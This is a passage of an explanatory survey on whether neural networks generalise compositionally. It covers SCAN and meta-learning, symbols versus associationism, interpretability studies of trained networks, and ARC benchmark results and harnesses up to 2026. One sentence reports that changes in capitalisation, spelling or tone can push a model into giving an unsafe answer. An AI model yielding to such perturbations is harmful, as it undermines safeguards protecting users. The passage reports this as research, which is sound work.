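*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), a follow-up co-written by Lake and Baroni, tested networks on new combinations of familiar words and found that they generalised considerably but still fell short of applying a rule. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), convolutional networks did better than recurrent ones, but their errors were unsystematic, which suggests that they had not fully mastered any of the rules either.

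### Practice at combining

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni suggested exposing a network to many small learning problems with similar rules. They tried this in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023) and called the method meta-learning for compositionality.

In ordinary training, "jump" keeps one meaning throughout, so a network can do well by memorising how people use each word. In the new method, the network trains on a long series of episodes, each with its own invented rules and word meanings. An episode shows a few instructions with their correct outputs, perhaps including "jump twice" and "skip", then asks for the output of "skip twice". Because the meanings change between episodes, the network can't reduce the loss by memorising them. It can only do so by working out the meanings from the current episode's examples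 and combining them. After training, the researchers freeze the weights, so the network has to learn any new words from the examples it is given.

Lake and Baroni compared an ordinary transformer trained in this way with 25 people. Both were given 14 instructions in an invented language, each paired with a sequence of coloured circles, and then had to respond to 10 new instructions.

| Measure | People | Network |
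|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct when the output was longer than any in the examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Share of errors that gave one circle for each word | 24.4% | 56.3% |

The network's figures are for answers sampled from its output probabilities. When it always gave its most probable answer, the network from the best of ten training runs got every answer right.

This is good evidence that a network without built-in symbols can combine new words systematically. Its close match with people is less impressive, because the researchers trained it with typical human mistakes as the target answer about as often as people made them, which partly determined its success rate. A symbolic model that knew the correct rules and made the same kinds of mistake predicted people's answers about as well as the network did. In a separate task, people guessed the outputs for unknown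 words without any examples. The network predicted these guesses much better than the symbolic model did, but it had been able to learn from other people's guesses in that task.

The method also reduced errors to less than 1% on SCAN's "jump" test and on similar tests in COGS, a collection of sentences for a system to translate into logical notation. These tests involve new words and new combinations of words. The method did not solve the parts of either collection that require longer outputs or more complex sentence structures than those in training. The network had learned to use new words in the kinds of combination it had practised, but it could not apply the rules without limit.

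*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that, after practice on many tasks, a network could combine colours and animals in ways that its current examples had not included. Like people, it learned better when examples of one kind were grouped than when the kinds alternated.

### Large language models

Devitt reported for New York University that the 2023 network and the human participants both did better on the instruction task than ChatGPT and GPT-4 did at the time. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were early models, so the comparison gives little guidance about current ones.

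By 2025, Griffiths and colleagues considered the evidence for large language models much more favourable. They point out that these models can combine ideas that are unlikely to have occurred together in training, for example by writing a proof about prime numbers in the style of Shakespeare. About 67% of the sentences GPT-2 produced had a grammatical structure that did not appear in its training data. Models that process images are about as good as people at checking whether a generated image matches a description with several parts.

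These examples show that large models often combine parts successfully, but they are weaker evidence than SCAN about how the models do it. In SCAN, the researchers knew exactly which combinations the network had seen. With a model trained on trillions of words, it is hard to be sure that a combination is new in the relevant way.

Griffiths and colleagues also report that changes in capitalisation, spelling or tone can make a model give an unsafe answer to a request it would otherwise handle properly, and that the statistics of its training data can interfere with its reasoning. They add that people are also affected by what they find plausible, for example when judging whether an argument is logically valid. They conclude that a gap in compositional ability remains between people and networks, but that it is smaller than ever.

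### Are symbols still necessary?

Psychologists used to cite people's ability to combine ideas, produce new sentences and learn quickly as evidence that the mind manipulates symbols. Griffiths and colleagues argue that this evidence no longer supports that conclusion, because neural networks now do the same things. They distinguish the problem a mind solves from the steps it takes to solve it. Grammar and logic may describe the problem very well even if neither people nor networks follow their rules step by step.

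They caution that the networks that behave this way learned from language, computer code or artificial tasks, all generated by symbolic systems. These networks also learned from far more data than a child receives. A language model may train on trillions of words, while a child hears something like 10 to 100 million, and models trained on a child's amount of text are much less capable. So even if networks show that symbols are not needed to perform well, they have not yet shown how a child could perform well without them.

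Rothschild argues instead that the same successes of modern AI have largely refuted an objection to associationism, the view that people and animals learn by gradually forming and adjusting associations in response to experience. Critics said that this mechanism was too weak to explain human thought. But networks that write text, generate images and play chess all learn by making small corrections to reduce an error, although researchers had to define the error differently for each task. In chess, for instance, the final result is weak evidence of whether any one move was good, so the network learns to predict how promising each position is.

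His conclusion depends on whether AI systems are good models of human learning, a question he leaves to psychologists and neuroscientists. He also distinguishes the training from the system it produces, because slow, associative training can produce a system that reasons through a new problem step by step, and that reasoning need not be associative. The designs of the networks also matter, and they go well beyond anything earlier associationists imagined. The success of one general learning method does not show that people are born without special biases for numbers, objects or other minds.

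In *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (Nautilus, 2018), Marcus argued that people learn relationships between variables, such as x = y + 2, and can apply them to any value without needing an example for each one. He expected neural networks to remain useful for perception, but thought general intelligence would require combining them with symbol manipulation. His claim that networks alone had made little progress with language and reasoning was reasonable in 2018 but is now badly out of date.

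Another part of Marcus's argument has lasted better. He said that the networks that succeeded in explaining human language contained mechanisms corresponding to operations on variables, whether or not their designers described them that way. The transformer gives this claim some support. Griffiths and colleagues note that its ability to use information at one position to find information at another resembles how a conventional computer looks things up in memory. A trained network's scores can't show whether it contains anything like symbols, because that depends on its internal workings.

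Lake and Baroni's 2023 network behaved systematically on new words, although it was an ordinary transformer without built-in symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn were therefore wrong if they meant that a neural network needs built-in symbols to behave systematically. Still, the design does not guarantee such behaviour, as they argued. When Lake and Baroni trained the same kind of transformer on episodes that only required copying an answer from the examples, it was very poor at predicting what people would do with new combinations. The systematic behaviour depended on the training episodes, which were generated by rules that people had written.

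Fodor and Pylyshyn also wanted to know why anyone who can think that dogs chase cats can also think that cats chase dogs. For a network, the explanation is now that it has practised such exchanges. This may be part of the explanation for people too, since children often hear words change places. But an ability that depends on practice may extend only to the kinds of combination practised. The 2023 network's ability, for example, did not extend to longer sequences. A symbolic program that can exchange two nouns can do so in a sentence of any length that fits in its memory.

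## Abstractions found inside trained networks

Researchers can look inside a network as well as score its answers. They can record every number it computes for an input, change some of those numbers, and run the rest of the calculation to see the effect. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, point out that nobody has this kind of access to a brain.

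### How layers discard position and pose

Buckner's account of abstraction, which he calls transformational abstraction, is based on convolutional networks. It starts from the practical difficulty that an image of a chair from the front has little in common, pixel for pixel, with an image of the same chair from above. Differences in size, position and angle cause this problem for almost every kind of object, so computer-vision researchers call them nuisance variables.

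A convolutional network processes an image in three steps. The first is convolution, which applies a small set of weights, called a filter, at every position. Suppose a row of pixels contains 0 for dark and 1 for light, and the filter subtracts each pixel from the one to its right. The result is 1 where dark changes to light and −1 where light changes to dark. The second step applies the function max(0, x), which turns the −1 into 0. The third step, pooling, keeps only the largest of several neighbouring results.

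| Row of pixels | After the filter | After max(0, x) | After pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 1 1 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 0 0 0 1 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1 1 0 0 0 | 0, −1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The first two rows have an edge in different places but give the same result. The last row gives 0 because its edge runs from light to dark. If a second filter detects light-to-dark edges and the network pools the results of both filters, all three rows give 1. Pooling therefore discards the differences between the results it pools, and training determines what the filters detect.

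A deep network repeats these steps. Later layers combine edges into corners and corners into figures, and their outputs vary less and less as the object moves or turns. Buckner, like Chollet, compares this to uncrumpling paper. Each sheet represents every view of one kind of object, and the layers unfold the sheets until a simple boundary can separate chairs from tables.

Buckner thinks this vindicates Locke, whose general idea of a triangle was "all and none" of the particular varieties. He treats the general idea as a region in the space of possible internal representations. The region includes both equilateral and scalene triangles but has no particular angles itself. Networks can also run similar steps in reverse to draw new chairs from chosen viewpoints. Berkeley and Hume needed this ability but could not explain it. Reversing the steps works only if networks keep some details during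 abstraction, and Buckner cites evidence that they do. In networks trained to recognise objects, information about nuisance variables was most accessible in the deepest layers.

The account improves on Locke's by explaining what determines which details are ignored. The designers determine part of this by building in the assumption that a feature's exact position doesn't affect what kind of thing an object is. The training examples and their labels determine the rest. The assumption works for chairs, but a network that learned to ignore rotation completely could not tell a 6 from a 9.

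Buckner himself doubts that convolution and pooling are enough for the most abstract properties, such as number. Seven things are still seven if one rearranges them or swaps them for others, and he does not see how a network could learn to ignore every such change through these operations alone. *Deeply Rational Machines* (Buckner, 2023) gives a larger role to other faculties that the empiricists described, such as memory, imagination and attention.

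### Similarity, identity and induction

Husserl's objection that things are always alike in some particular respect also applies to these networks. If a network represents "red" only by likeness to earlier red things, something must already have picked out colour as the relevant respect. Comparing likenesses with other likenesses only postpones the problem, because those likenesses must also be alike in some respect.

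The regress stops if the network doesn't have to identify the respect in which examples are alike. Training adjusts the filters until the outputs match the labels, and the resulting filters respond to colour or shape without a further comparison. But where people supplied the labels, they already had the concept, so this reply is a better explanation of how a network can acquire a distinction than of how anyone first drew it.

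The American philosopher W. V. Quine pointed out that someone who has the concept of an apple can tell one apple from two, and can ask whether this is the apple she saw yesterday. Responding to how apple-like a scene is gives her neither ability. Similarly, an image classifier may output "triangle" whether the picture contains one triangle or three. Quine's point is a good reason to deny that such a classifier has the ordinary concept of a triangle. It doesn't rule out a network learning about identity, and some networks have learned to judge whether two things are the same.

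In *How Aristotle is Fixing Deep Learning's Flaws*, published in The Gradient, Paul Blazek argues that the training of deep networks leaves out induction, the step from examples to a general principle. He compares a network's output to a deduction, which gradient descent then corrects slightly, and argues that no step searches for what the examples have in common. He likens the result to a monkey painstakingly taught to play a few piano pieces. As evidence, he cites failures on out-of-distribution cases and on images with changes too small for people to notice.

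Blazek builds Aristotle's genus and differentia into the parts of his alternative, the "essence neural network". Some units learn to separate one concept from everything else, and others learn to separate two particular concepts from each other. He says his prototypes match or surpass ordinary networks and that some can be translated directly into computer code.

A trained network may contain a principle even though gradient descent has no separate step for finding one. He is therefore wrong to infer from the training process that the network lacks one.

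### An algorithm for clock arithmetic

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed the inner workings of a small transformer that had learned to add numbers modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, which wraps around to 37. There are 12,769 possible sums, and the network trained on about 30% of them. It memorised these first and did badly on the rest. Much later in training, its accuracy on the rest rose sharply, a pattern called grokking.

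The team found that the trained network turned each number into an angle. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The network represented a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), did the same for b, and combined them in accordance with a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

It then gave each possible answer c a score based on cos(w(a + b − c)). For 100 + 50 and c = 37, the angle is a whole number of turns, so the cosine is 1. The wrong answer 38 scores 0.998 if k is 1, but −0.65 if k is 41. The network added up the scores for several values of k, and only the right answer scores 1 for all of them.

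The team found only a few values of k in the network's weights and internal representations. Removing those few ruined the network's performance, while removing the others improved it slightly. The network was therefore using the angles to get its answers. The team also tracked the algorithm as it formed gradually during training, well before the sudden rise in accuracy.

This result is a clear counterexample to the claim that gradient descent can only produce networks that judge inputs by their resemblance to training examples. A person would add the numbers and subtract 113 if the sum was 113 or more. The network learned the same exact rule but applies it by a procedure hardly anyone would use. However, its rule covers only the 113 numbers it was built to accept, all of which it had seen in training.

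### From decoding to intervention

A common way to look for a concept inside a network is to train a probe, a second and usually much simpler program, to predict the concept from the network's internal representations. If the probe correctly predicts from these representations whether a photograph contains a bird, researchers say they have decoded "bird" from the network.

A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the network uses it. A powerful enough probe could decode "bird" from the original pixels, before the network has processed them. A network that sorts animals may also preserve information about the sky behind them that has no effect on its answer. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) adds that when a probe can decode several different descriptions of a situation from the same numbers, it cannot show which of them the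 network relies on.

Geiger and colleagues set out three conditions for saying that part of a network represents something. The part must carry information about that thing, the network must use the information in its task, and it must be possible for the part to misrepresent the thing. Researchers can test the second condition by changing the part and checking whether the output changes as it should.

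A task that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees illustrates this. The learner sees two pairs of objects and says whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects are the same in both pairs or different in both. One possible algorithm checks the first pair, then the second, and answers yes if the results agree. If the input is two circles followed by a circle and a square, the first pair is the same and the second is different, so the answer is no.

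To test whether a network works this way, researchers run it on another input whose first two shapes differ. They copy the numbers that supposedly hold the result for that pair and paste them into the original run. If the hypothesis is right, the network will now answer yes, even though its input still contains two circles, because its answer depends on the stored result for the first pair, which is now false. When such swaps have the predicted effects throughout, Geiger and colleagues call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler description that correctly predicts the effects of interventions.

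Geiger and other colleagues found this algorithm in a network that had learned the task by ordinary training. They could locate the result for the first pair only after rotating the space of internal representations, so that each new coordinate was a weighted mixture of many units. No set of individual units corresponded to that result.

Redescribing a network too freely can reveal steps that the network never computes. For example, a circuit might compute the result for the first pair and separately compute the final answer directly from all four objects, without checking the second pair alone. The first result and the final answer together determine the second result, so a flexible enough redescription will "find" the missing step. Researchers usually limit themselves to rotations and other linear changes, and Geiger and colleagues treat it as an open question which redescriptions should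 count.

### Rules and roles in language models

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) looked for similar structure in Llama3-70B, an openly available language model. The researchers gave the model two short sequences and the start of a third, such as "cup dog cup, pen hat pen, sky fig". The pattern is ABA, so the next word should be "sky". If the examples had been "dog cup cup" and "hat pen pen", the pattern would be ABB and the answer "fig". The researchers used randomly chosen pieces of text so that the model could not rely on familiar associations. It answered correctly 95% of the time.

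The team traced the answer to three groups of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text. In early layers, some heads compare the words in each example and mark the last one as an A or a B. Heads in the middle layers use these marks to predict which letter comes next. Later heads look up the word that letter stands for in the unfinished sequence.

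The intervention used pairs such as "cup dog cup" and "dog cup cup". Both end in "cup", but the last word is an A in the first and a B in the second. The team copied the output of particular heads at that word from one run into the other. The model's preference moved towards the answer that the other rule requires. This would not have happened if the heads carried only the word "cup", so they carried information about the word's role. The task has only two rules and does not show how often the model relies on such mechanisms when it writes ordinary text.

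Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small models on the same kind of task to find out when such mechanisms form. They replaced the average internal pattern for role A with the one for role B, or the reverse, and counted how often the model switched to the other rule's answer, which they call the flip rate.

| Training data | Flip rate |
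|---|---|
| Vocabulary of 100, two rules | 5% |
| Vocabulary of 100, ten rules | 95% |
| Vocabulary of 500 or more, two rules | close to 100% |
| Any word can be A or B | 98% |
| Every word is always A or always B | near 0% |

The last two rows come from an experiment in which every model was almost perfect on new examples from its training distribution, so that accuracy would not have distinguished them. When the researchers reversed the words' usual roles, models trained on fixed roles failed if they had a vocabulary of 100 but passed if their vocabulary was larger. A low flip rate is weaker evidence than a high one, because a model might encode the rule somewhere this intervention doesn't reach.

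Li and Webb also removed features of the transformer that seemed suited to handling symbols. The flip rate stayed at about 90% or higher. Even plain layered networks without attention developed the same signs of symbolic processing. At least for this task, varied data mattered more than the transformer's resemblance to a computer looking things up in memory.

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) proposes that networks encode structure in lists of numbers by combining each item, or filler, with a role such as "subject" or "first". If a network instead represented a sentence by adding up one pattern for each word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same representation.

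In the simplest case, let A be 1 and C be 3, and let the roles "first" and "second" be [1, 0] and [0, 1]. Multiplying each letter's number by its role and adding the results gives [3, 1] for CA and [1, 3] for AC. Stretching and rotating the space makes the numbers unreadable to people but keeps the information about order. A single unit can therefore look meaningless even when the units together have a clear structure, which weakens another of Blazek's complaints, that units in ordinary networks respond to meaningless mixtures of examples.

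McCoy and colleagues tested the proposal on networks that had learned to reverse lists of letters. They fitted a formula of this type to each network's representations, then fed the formula's output to the part of the network that produces the answer. When the roles recorded each letter's distance from both ends of the list, each of the ten networks still got at least 99.98% of the answers right. A formula that recorded the letters without their positions did very badly.

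The team reports similar structure in seven language models, along with successful interventions. For example, they edited a model's representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" to move "clever" to the other noun, and the model then behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". These results are strong evidence that the models use information about roles, but they do not show how the models compute this information. The researchers also had to propose the roles themselves, and a formula can fit well while making distinctions that the network does not.

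### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Johannes Kepler found that the planets' orbits are ellipses, which let him predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by gravity, a force that also applies to falling objects and tides. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns this force.

"What Has a Foundation Model Found?" describes a transformer trained on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. The transformer was then trained further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. A network that already used Newton's law should need few examples to learn this, but the transformer's force predictions were poor.

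The team also searched for the formula that best described the model's force predictions. The true gravitational force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. For five samples of solar systems, the search found five different formulas, all wrong. In one, the force depended on only one mass and not on distance. The same search found the correct law when the team applied it to a model given the true masses, positions and velocities.

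In a related experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained networks on the moves of many Othello games, then trained them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often contained errors but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. The networks had kept the information needed to predict the next move and lost other facts about the position. This is a form of abstraction, but the training task determined which facts were incidental.

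*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the missing force law partly to how Vafa and colleagues presented the data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own initially random pattern, so the network had to learn that neighbouring positions are close together. Liu's team used the coordinates themselves, and added random noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how many past positions the network received.

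With only two past positions, a probe could decode the force almost perfectly. With 100, it decoded the force less accurately, but could read off the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly. The reason is that, over a short time step,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A network that sees only two positions has to work out the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. A network that sees 100 can fit an ellipse and continue along it, and the networks that saw 100 predicted more accurately.

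Liu and colleagues show that an ordinary transformer can develop a representation of force, but they chose two positions because they knew the form of Newton's law. They also relied on probes and did not test whether changing the decoded force would change the predicted orbit. They did not repeat Vafa's test of further training on a new task. Their result explains why the first network may not have needed the force, but leaves open whether their network could apply it to anything besides orbits.

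### The same output from different insides

In 2025 Akarsh Kumar and colleagues compared networks that produce the same picture by taking the coordinates of each point and outputting its colour or brightness. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The team used gradient descent to train others to reproduce those pictures. In the Picbreeder network for a skull, changing certain single weights altered a meaningful feature, such as how far the mouth was open. Changing weights in the trained copy tended to distort the picture in ways that made no sense.

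Kumar and colleagues suggest that ordinary training often produces "fractured entangled representations", in which a network stores one regularity in several disconnected pieces and mixes features that should vary separately. They suspect this could also limit how well large models handle new cases or learn new things.

The comparison shows that networks with identical outputs can have very different internal structures. It is much weaker evidence about large models, because a network that has to reproduce only one skull can do so without representing how mouths open. Li and Webb's results suggest that varied training data can make a difference here, although they studied a quite different task.

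Chen Shani and colleagues (2025) compared language models with people, using ratings from classic experiments on categories, including Rosch's. They grouped words by how similar the models' internal representations of them were. The groups matched human categories such as "bird" and "furniture" better than chance, but an item's closeness to its category within a model was only weakly related to how typical people found the item. By the team's measure, the models also compressed information more efficiently than people did. The team suggests that human categories keep detail that people need for purposes other than efficient storage.

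This is evidence that models match people more closely on broad categories than on the internal structure of those categories. But distances between words, like probes, show what a representation contains, not how the model uses it. Even if "robin" is no closer to "bird" than "penguin" is in a model's representations, the model's output might still describe a robin as the more typical bird, because its training text contains many sentences in which people treat robins that way.

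## Unfamiliar puzzles and the concepts used to solve them

Outside researchers usually can't inspect the internals of the largest commercial models, because their owners keep the weights private. Most evidence about how those models handle new problems therefore comes from their answers. Answers to familiar kinds of question reveal little, since the training data may have included very similar ones. Test designers have therefore tried to write problems that are new to every system but manageable for people.

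The best-known tests of this sort began with François Chollet, who had argued that networks generalise only "locally". In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he objected to judging intelligence by skill at a task, because enough practice or built-in knowledge can produce almost any skill. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew beforehand and how much experience it needed. If one player takes five rounds to learn a new card game and another takes five million to reach the same standard, they are equally skilled, but the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

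### A puzzle with nine cells

Chollet applied this definition in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and infers the rule for changing the first grid in each pair into the second. The puzzles require some knowledge of objects, counting and basic geometry, but no knowledge of language or facts about the world.

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, discuss one of the simplest puzzles. Each grid has three rows of three cells, and each row contains one grey cell and two black ones. The position of the grey cell determines the colour of the whole row in the output:

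| Grey cell in the input row | Output row |
|---|---|
| Left | Red, red, red |
| Middle | Yellow, yellow, yellow |
| Right | Green, green, green |

If the grey cells in a new grid are on the right, left and middle, from top to bottom, the output rows are green, red and yellow. The solver has to notice that the position of the grey cell in each row determines the colour of that row alone. Most people can do this from a handful of examples.

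Like any finite set of examples, these fit more than one rule, and the rules can give different answers on wider grids. If the second cell in a row of nine is grey, someone who divides the row into thirds will answer red, while someone who thinks red belongs only to the first cell and green only to the last will answer yellow. One collection of programs for generating extra examples uses thirds to extend this puzzle to wide rows, while another keeps to three cells. Beger and colleagues tested rules that models had written for ARC puzzles against examples from the broader collection, and only about 3% passed. They don't count this against the models, since nobody could have inferred the broader rules from the original examples.

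### How models overtook the first two versions

The first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, remained difficult for AI systems for about five years. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best competition entry reached 53.5%, using a network that kept training on each puzzle's examples during the test. Late that year, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76% at a low setting and 88% at a high one on a different hidden set. By 2026, leading models scored close to the maximum on ARC-AGI-1.

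ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with puzzles that take people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for the originals. The best entry in that year's competition scored 24%, but commercial reasoning models improved quickly on this version too.

The foundation, which runs the ARC Prize competitions, suspects that part of the improvement came from practice. A developer can have a model invent puzzles of the same kind, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful working, and repeat this millions of times. As evidence, the foundation cites a test of Google's Gemini 3. The prompt presented the grids as numbers without a colour key, yet the model wrote in its working that 3 was green and 6 magenta, as they are in ARC.

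Replacing the digits with symbols such as "?" and "@" leaves every puzzle logically unchanged, but it lowered the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. On public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, the model scored 77% and 81% in two runs with digits, but 63% and 67% with symbols. On ARC-AGI-2 it fell from about 23% to about 15%. Some of the drop may be because the model reads rows of punctuation less reliably than rows of digits, rather than because the format is unfamiliar. But even with symbols it solved about two-thirds of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, so familiarity with the format can't explain most of its success.

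### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the pairs of grids with 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The game waits for each move, so quick reactions don't help. It contains no words, numbers or familiar signs such as green for "go". Each game starts with an easy level, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. *ARC Prize 2025* had promised that the benchmark's scoring would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and machines learn.

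Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means only that some people solved each game, and a typical person might not be able to solve them all. For each level, the foundation ranked the people who finished it by number of actions and used the middle person's count as the human baseline.

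A system's score on a level is

(human baseline actions / system's actions)²

If the baseline is 10 actions and the system takes 20, it scores 25%. If it takes 100, the formula gives 1%. A cap prevents a system from gaining much by beating the baseline. In a game with five levels, the levels have weights from 1 to 5, so the last counts for a third of the total. A system that matches the baseline on levels 1 and 2, takes twice as many actions on levels 3 and 4, and never finishes level 5 scores

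(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25) / 15 ≈ 32%

A system that finishes most of the levels can thus score 32%. A total below 1%, however, means that the system failed to finish most levels. The foundation stops a system after about five times the human number of actions, and a system that finishes a level within this limit gets at least 4% for it.

The scores rose within six months from almost nothing to almost everything:

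| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March (revised in April) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September, same day | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from *OpenAI GPT-5.6* in The Algorithmic Bridge, a commentator's newsletter. The figure for Opus 5 comes from the ARC Prize Foundation's July report on that model. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September results. These scores are for 55 games that the foundation doesn't publish, although it has to send them to the companies' servers to test a model.

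### What a model remembers between moves

A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. In ARC-AGI-3, it sends the model each new picture of the game, passes the model's chosen action back to the game, and determines how much of its earlier work the model can still see. A language model has no access to earlier requests unless the harness supplies them again, so the harness can make a large difference.

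With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and shortens the record when it gets too long. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter harness. The 99.9% score came from a slightly lower setting, where the model scored 54.8% with the Standard harness.

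OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* attributes much of the confusion in GPT-5.6 Sol's games to lost memory, because the harness discarded all the model's private reasoning after every action. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this explanation, but the results for Astra support it, since they differ greatly between harnesses at the same setting.

The Standard figure is better for comparing models from different companies. The Provider Adapter figure seems fairer for comparing a model with people, because the people who set the baseline remembered what they had just been thinking.

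Some harnesses preserve a model's memory and also supply a hand-made strategy. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of its published games, then tested them on others. With one harness, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game. The foundation concluded that a hand-made strategy can work very well in games it suits but not in others, so it leaves such results off its official list. ARC Prize describes the Provider Adapter harness as containing no strategy for the games.

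### Errors in the spring and success in September

In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 records of the two models' play, including their written reasoning. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 had scored 0.18%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes their mistakes in detail.

Models often discovered what an action did without working out what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth move that one action turned a container and by its sixth that another poured paint. It never worked out that it should turn the container to the right position and then use it to reproduce a target picture.

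Both models also mistook new games for old ones, such as Tetris, Frogger or Pong. GPT-5.5 mistook one game for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, and wasted its moves playing it that way. The models generalised from similarities to games they knew, but relied on the wrong features.

Passing a level could also reinforce a wrong theory of the game. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of another game in 37 actions using the theory that a click would teleport its character. The game was about pushing shapes and matching them, but the first level was simple enough to pass despite the mistake. The model applied the same theory to the second level and never recovered.

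Opus tended to settle on a false rule and keep it, while GPT-5.5 sometimes found the right idea but then moved on to other possibilities. The Decoder wrote that the analysis would strengthen the argument of critics who say that language models interpolate between learned patterns instead of forming abstract rules.

Four months later, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize reports that it wrote down the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves. Written reasoning doesn't perfectly reflect what produced a model's actions, but a system that kept mistaking new games for Breakout could hardly have finished them in so few actions. The spring errors were therefore due to the particular models and the memory their harness allowed them, not to a fixed limit of language models.

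Astra's score doesn't show how much practice went into it. The foundation designed the hidden games to differ from the published ones, but it had warned that a developer could train a model on many invented games of the same general kind. Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI did this. The test also counts only actions in the game, not the reasoning between moves or the training beforehand. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $340 per game, averaged over 55 games.

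Questions that nobody has answered give some protection against memorised solutions. Epoch AI, a research organisation, used this approach in a September 2026 test made up of open problems from the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, whose answers no training set could have contained. A solution can still rely on methods from the training data, as a mathematician's relies on what she has read. Such a test can therefore exclude copied answers, but it doesn't show how far a known method had to be extended.

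### Rules and the statistics they leave behind

Even on a new puzzle, a correct answer doesn't show which concept the learner used. Any rule produces statistical regularities, and a learner may pick up on these without learning the rule. In a symmetrical pattern, for instance, cells tend to match those on the other side, and a learner could use some of those matches without representing symmetry.

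In *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* (2023), Sreejan Kumar and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities. In their task, a player tries to uncover all the red tiles on a small board while uncovering as few blue ones as possible. Some boards followed an abstract rule, such as symmetry. The team also trained a network to predict a hidden tile from the other tiles, then used its predictions to generate comparison boards. These had much the same local statistics as the rule-based boards, but no rule had produced them.

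People did better on the boards with a rule, while the networks typically did better on the matched boards. This is good evidence that people and the networks had different inductive biases, because a learner that used only the shared statistics should have found both sets about equally easy. But the networks were small and trained from scratch on this one game, without any language data, so we can infer little from this about a large model trained on millions of descriptions of symmetry.

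### Intended and unintended rules

Psychologists distinguish between performance, the score someone obtains, and competence, the general ability the tester wants to measure. A score can overstate or understate that ability. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) looked for both kinds of error in reasoning models.

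Researchers tested models on ConceptARC, a set of 480 ARC-style problems that covers 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different". Each model had to give the output grid and state its rule in words. The researchers sorted these rules into those the puzzle designers intended, unintended rules that still fitted the examples, and rules that did not fit the examples.

In one problem, the examples show several shapes, and the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom ones. One person wrote almost exactly that. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for their colour, and removing the first two. That rule fits all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another problem, the answer is the colour in the middle. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 looked for the values that occurred least often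 and took the second smallest of them, which happened to give the right answer.

With the puzzles written as numbers, OpenAI's o3 got 77.1% right at a medium reasoning setting. People, who saw pictures, got 73%. When o3 could also run computer code, it scored 75.6%, and the rules behind the right answers in that setting compare with people's as follows:

| Rule behind a right answer | o3 | People |
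|---|---|---|
| Intended | 72.7% | 74.0% |
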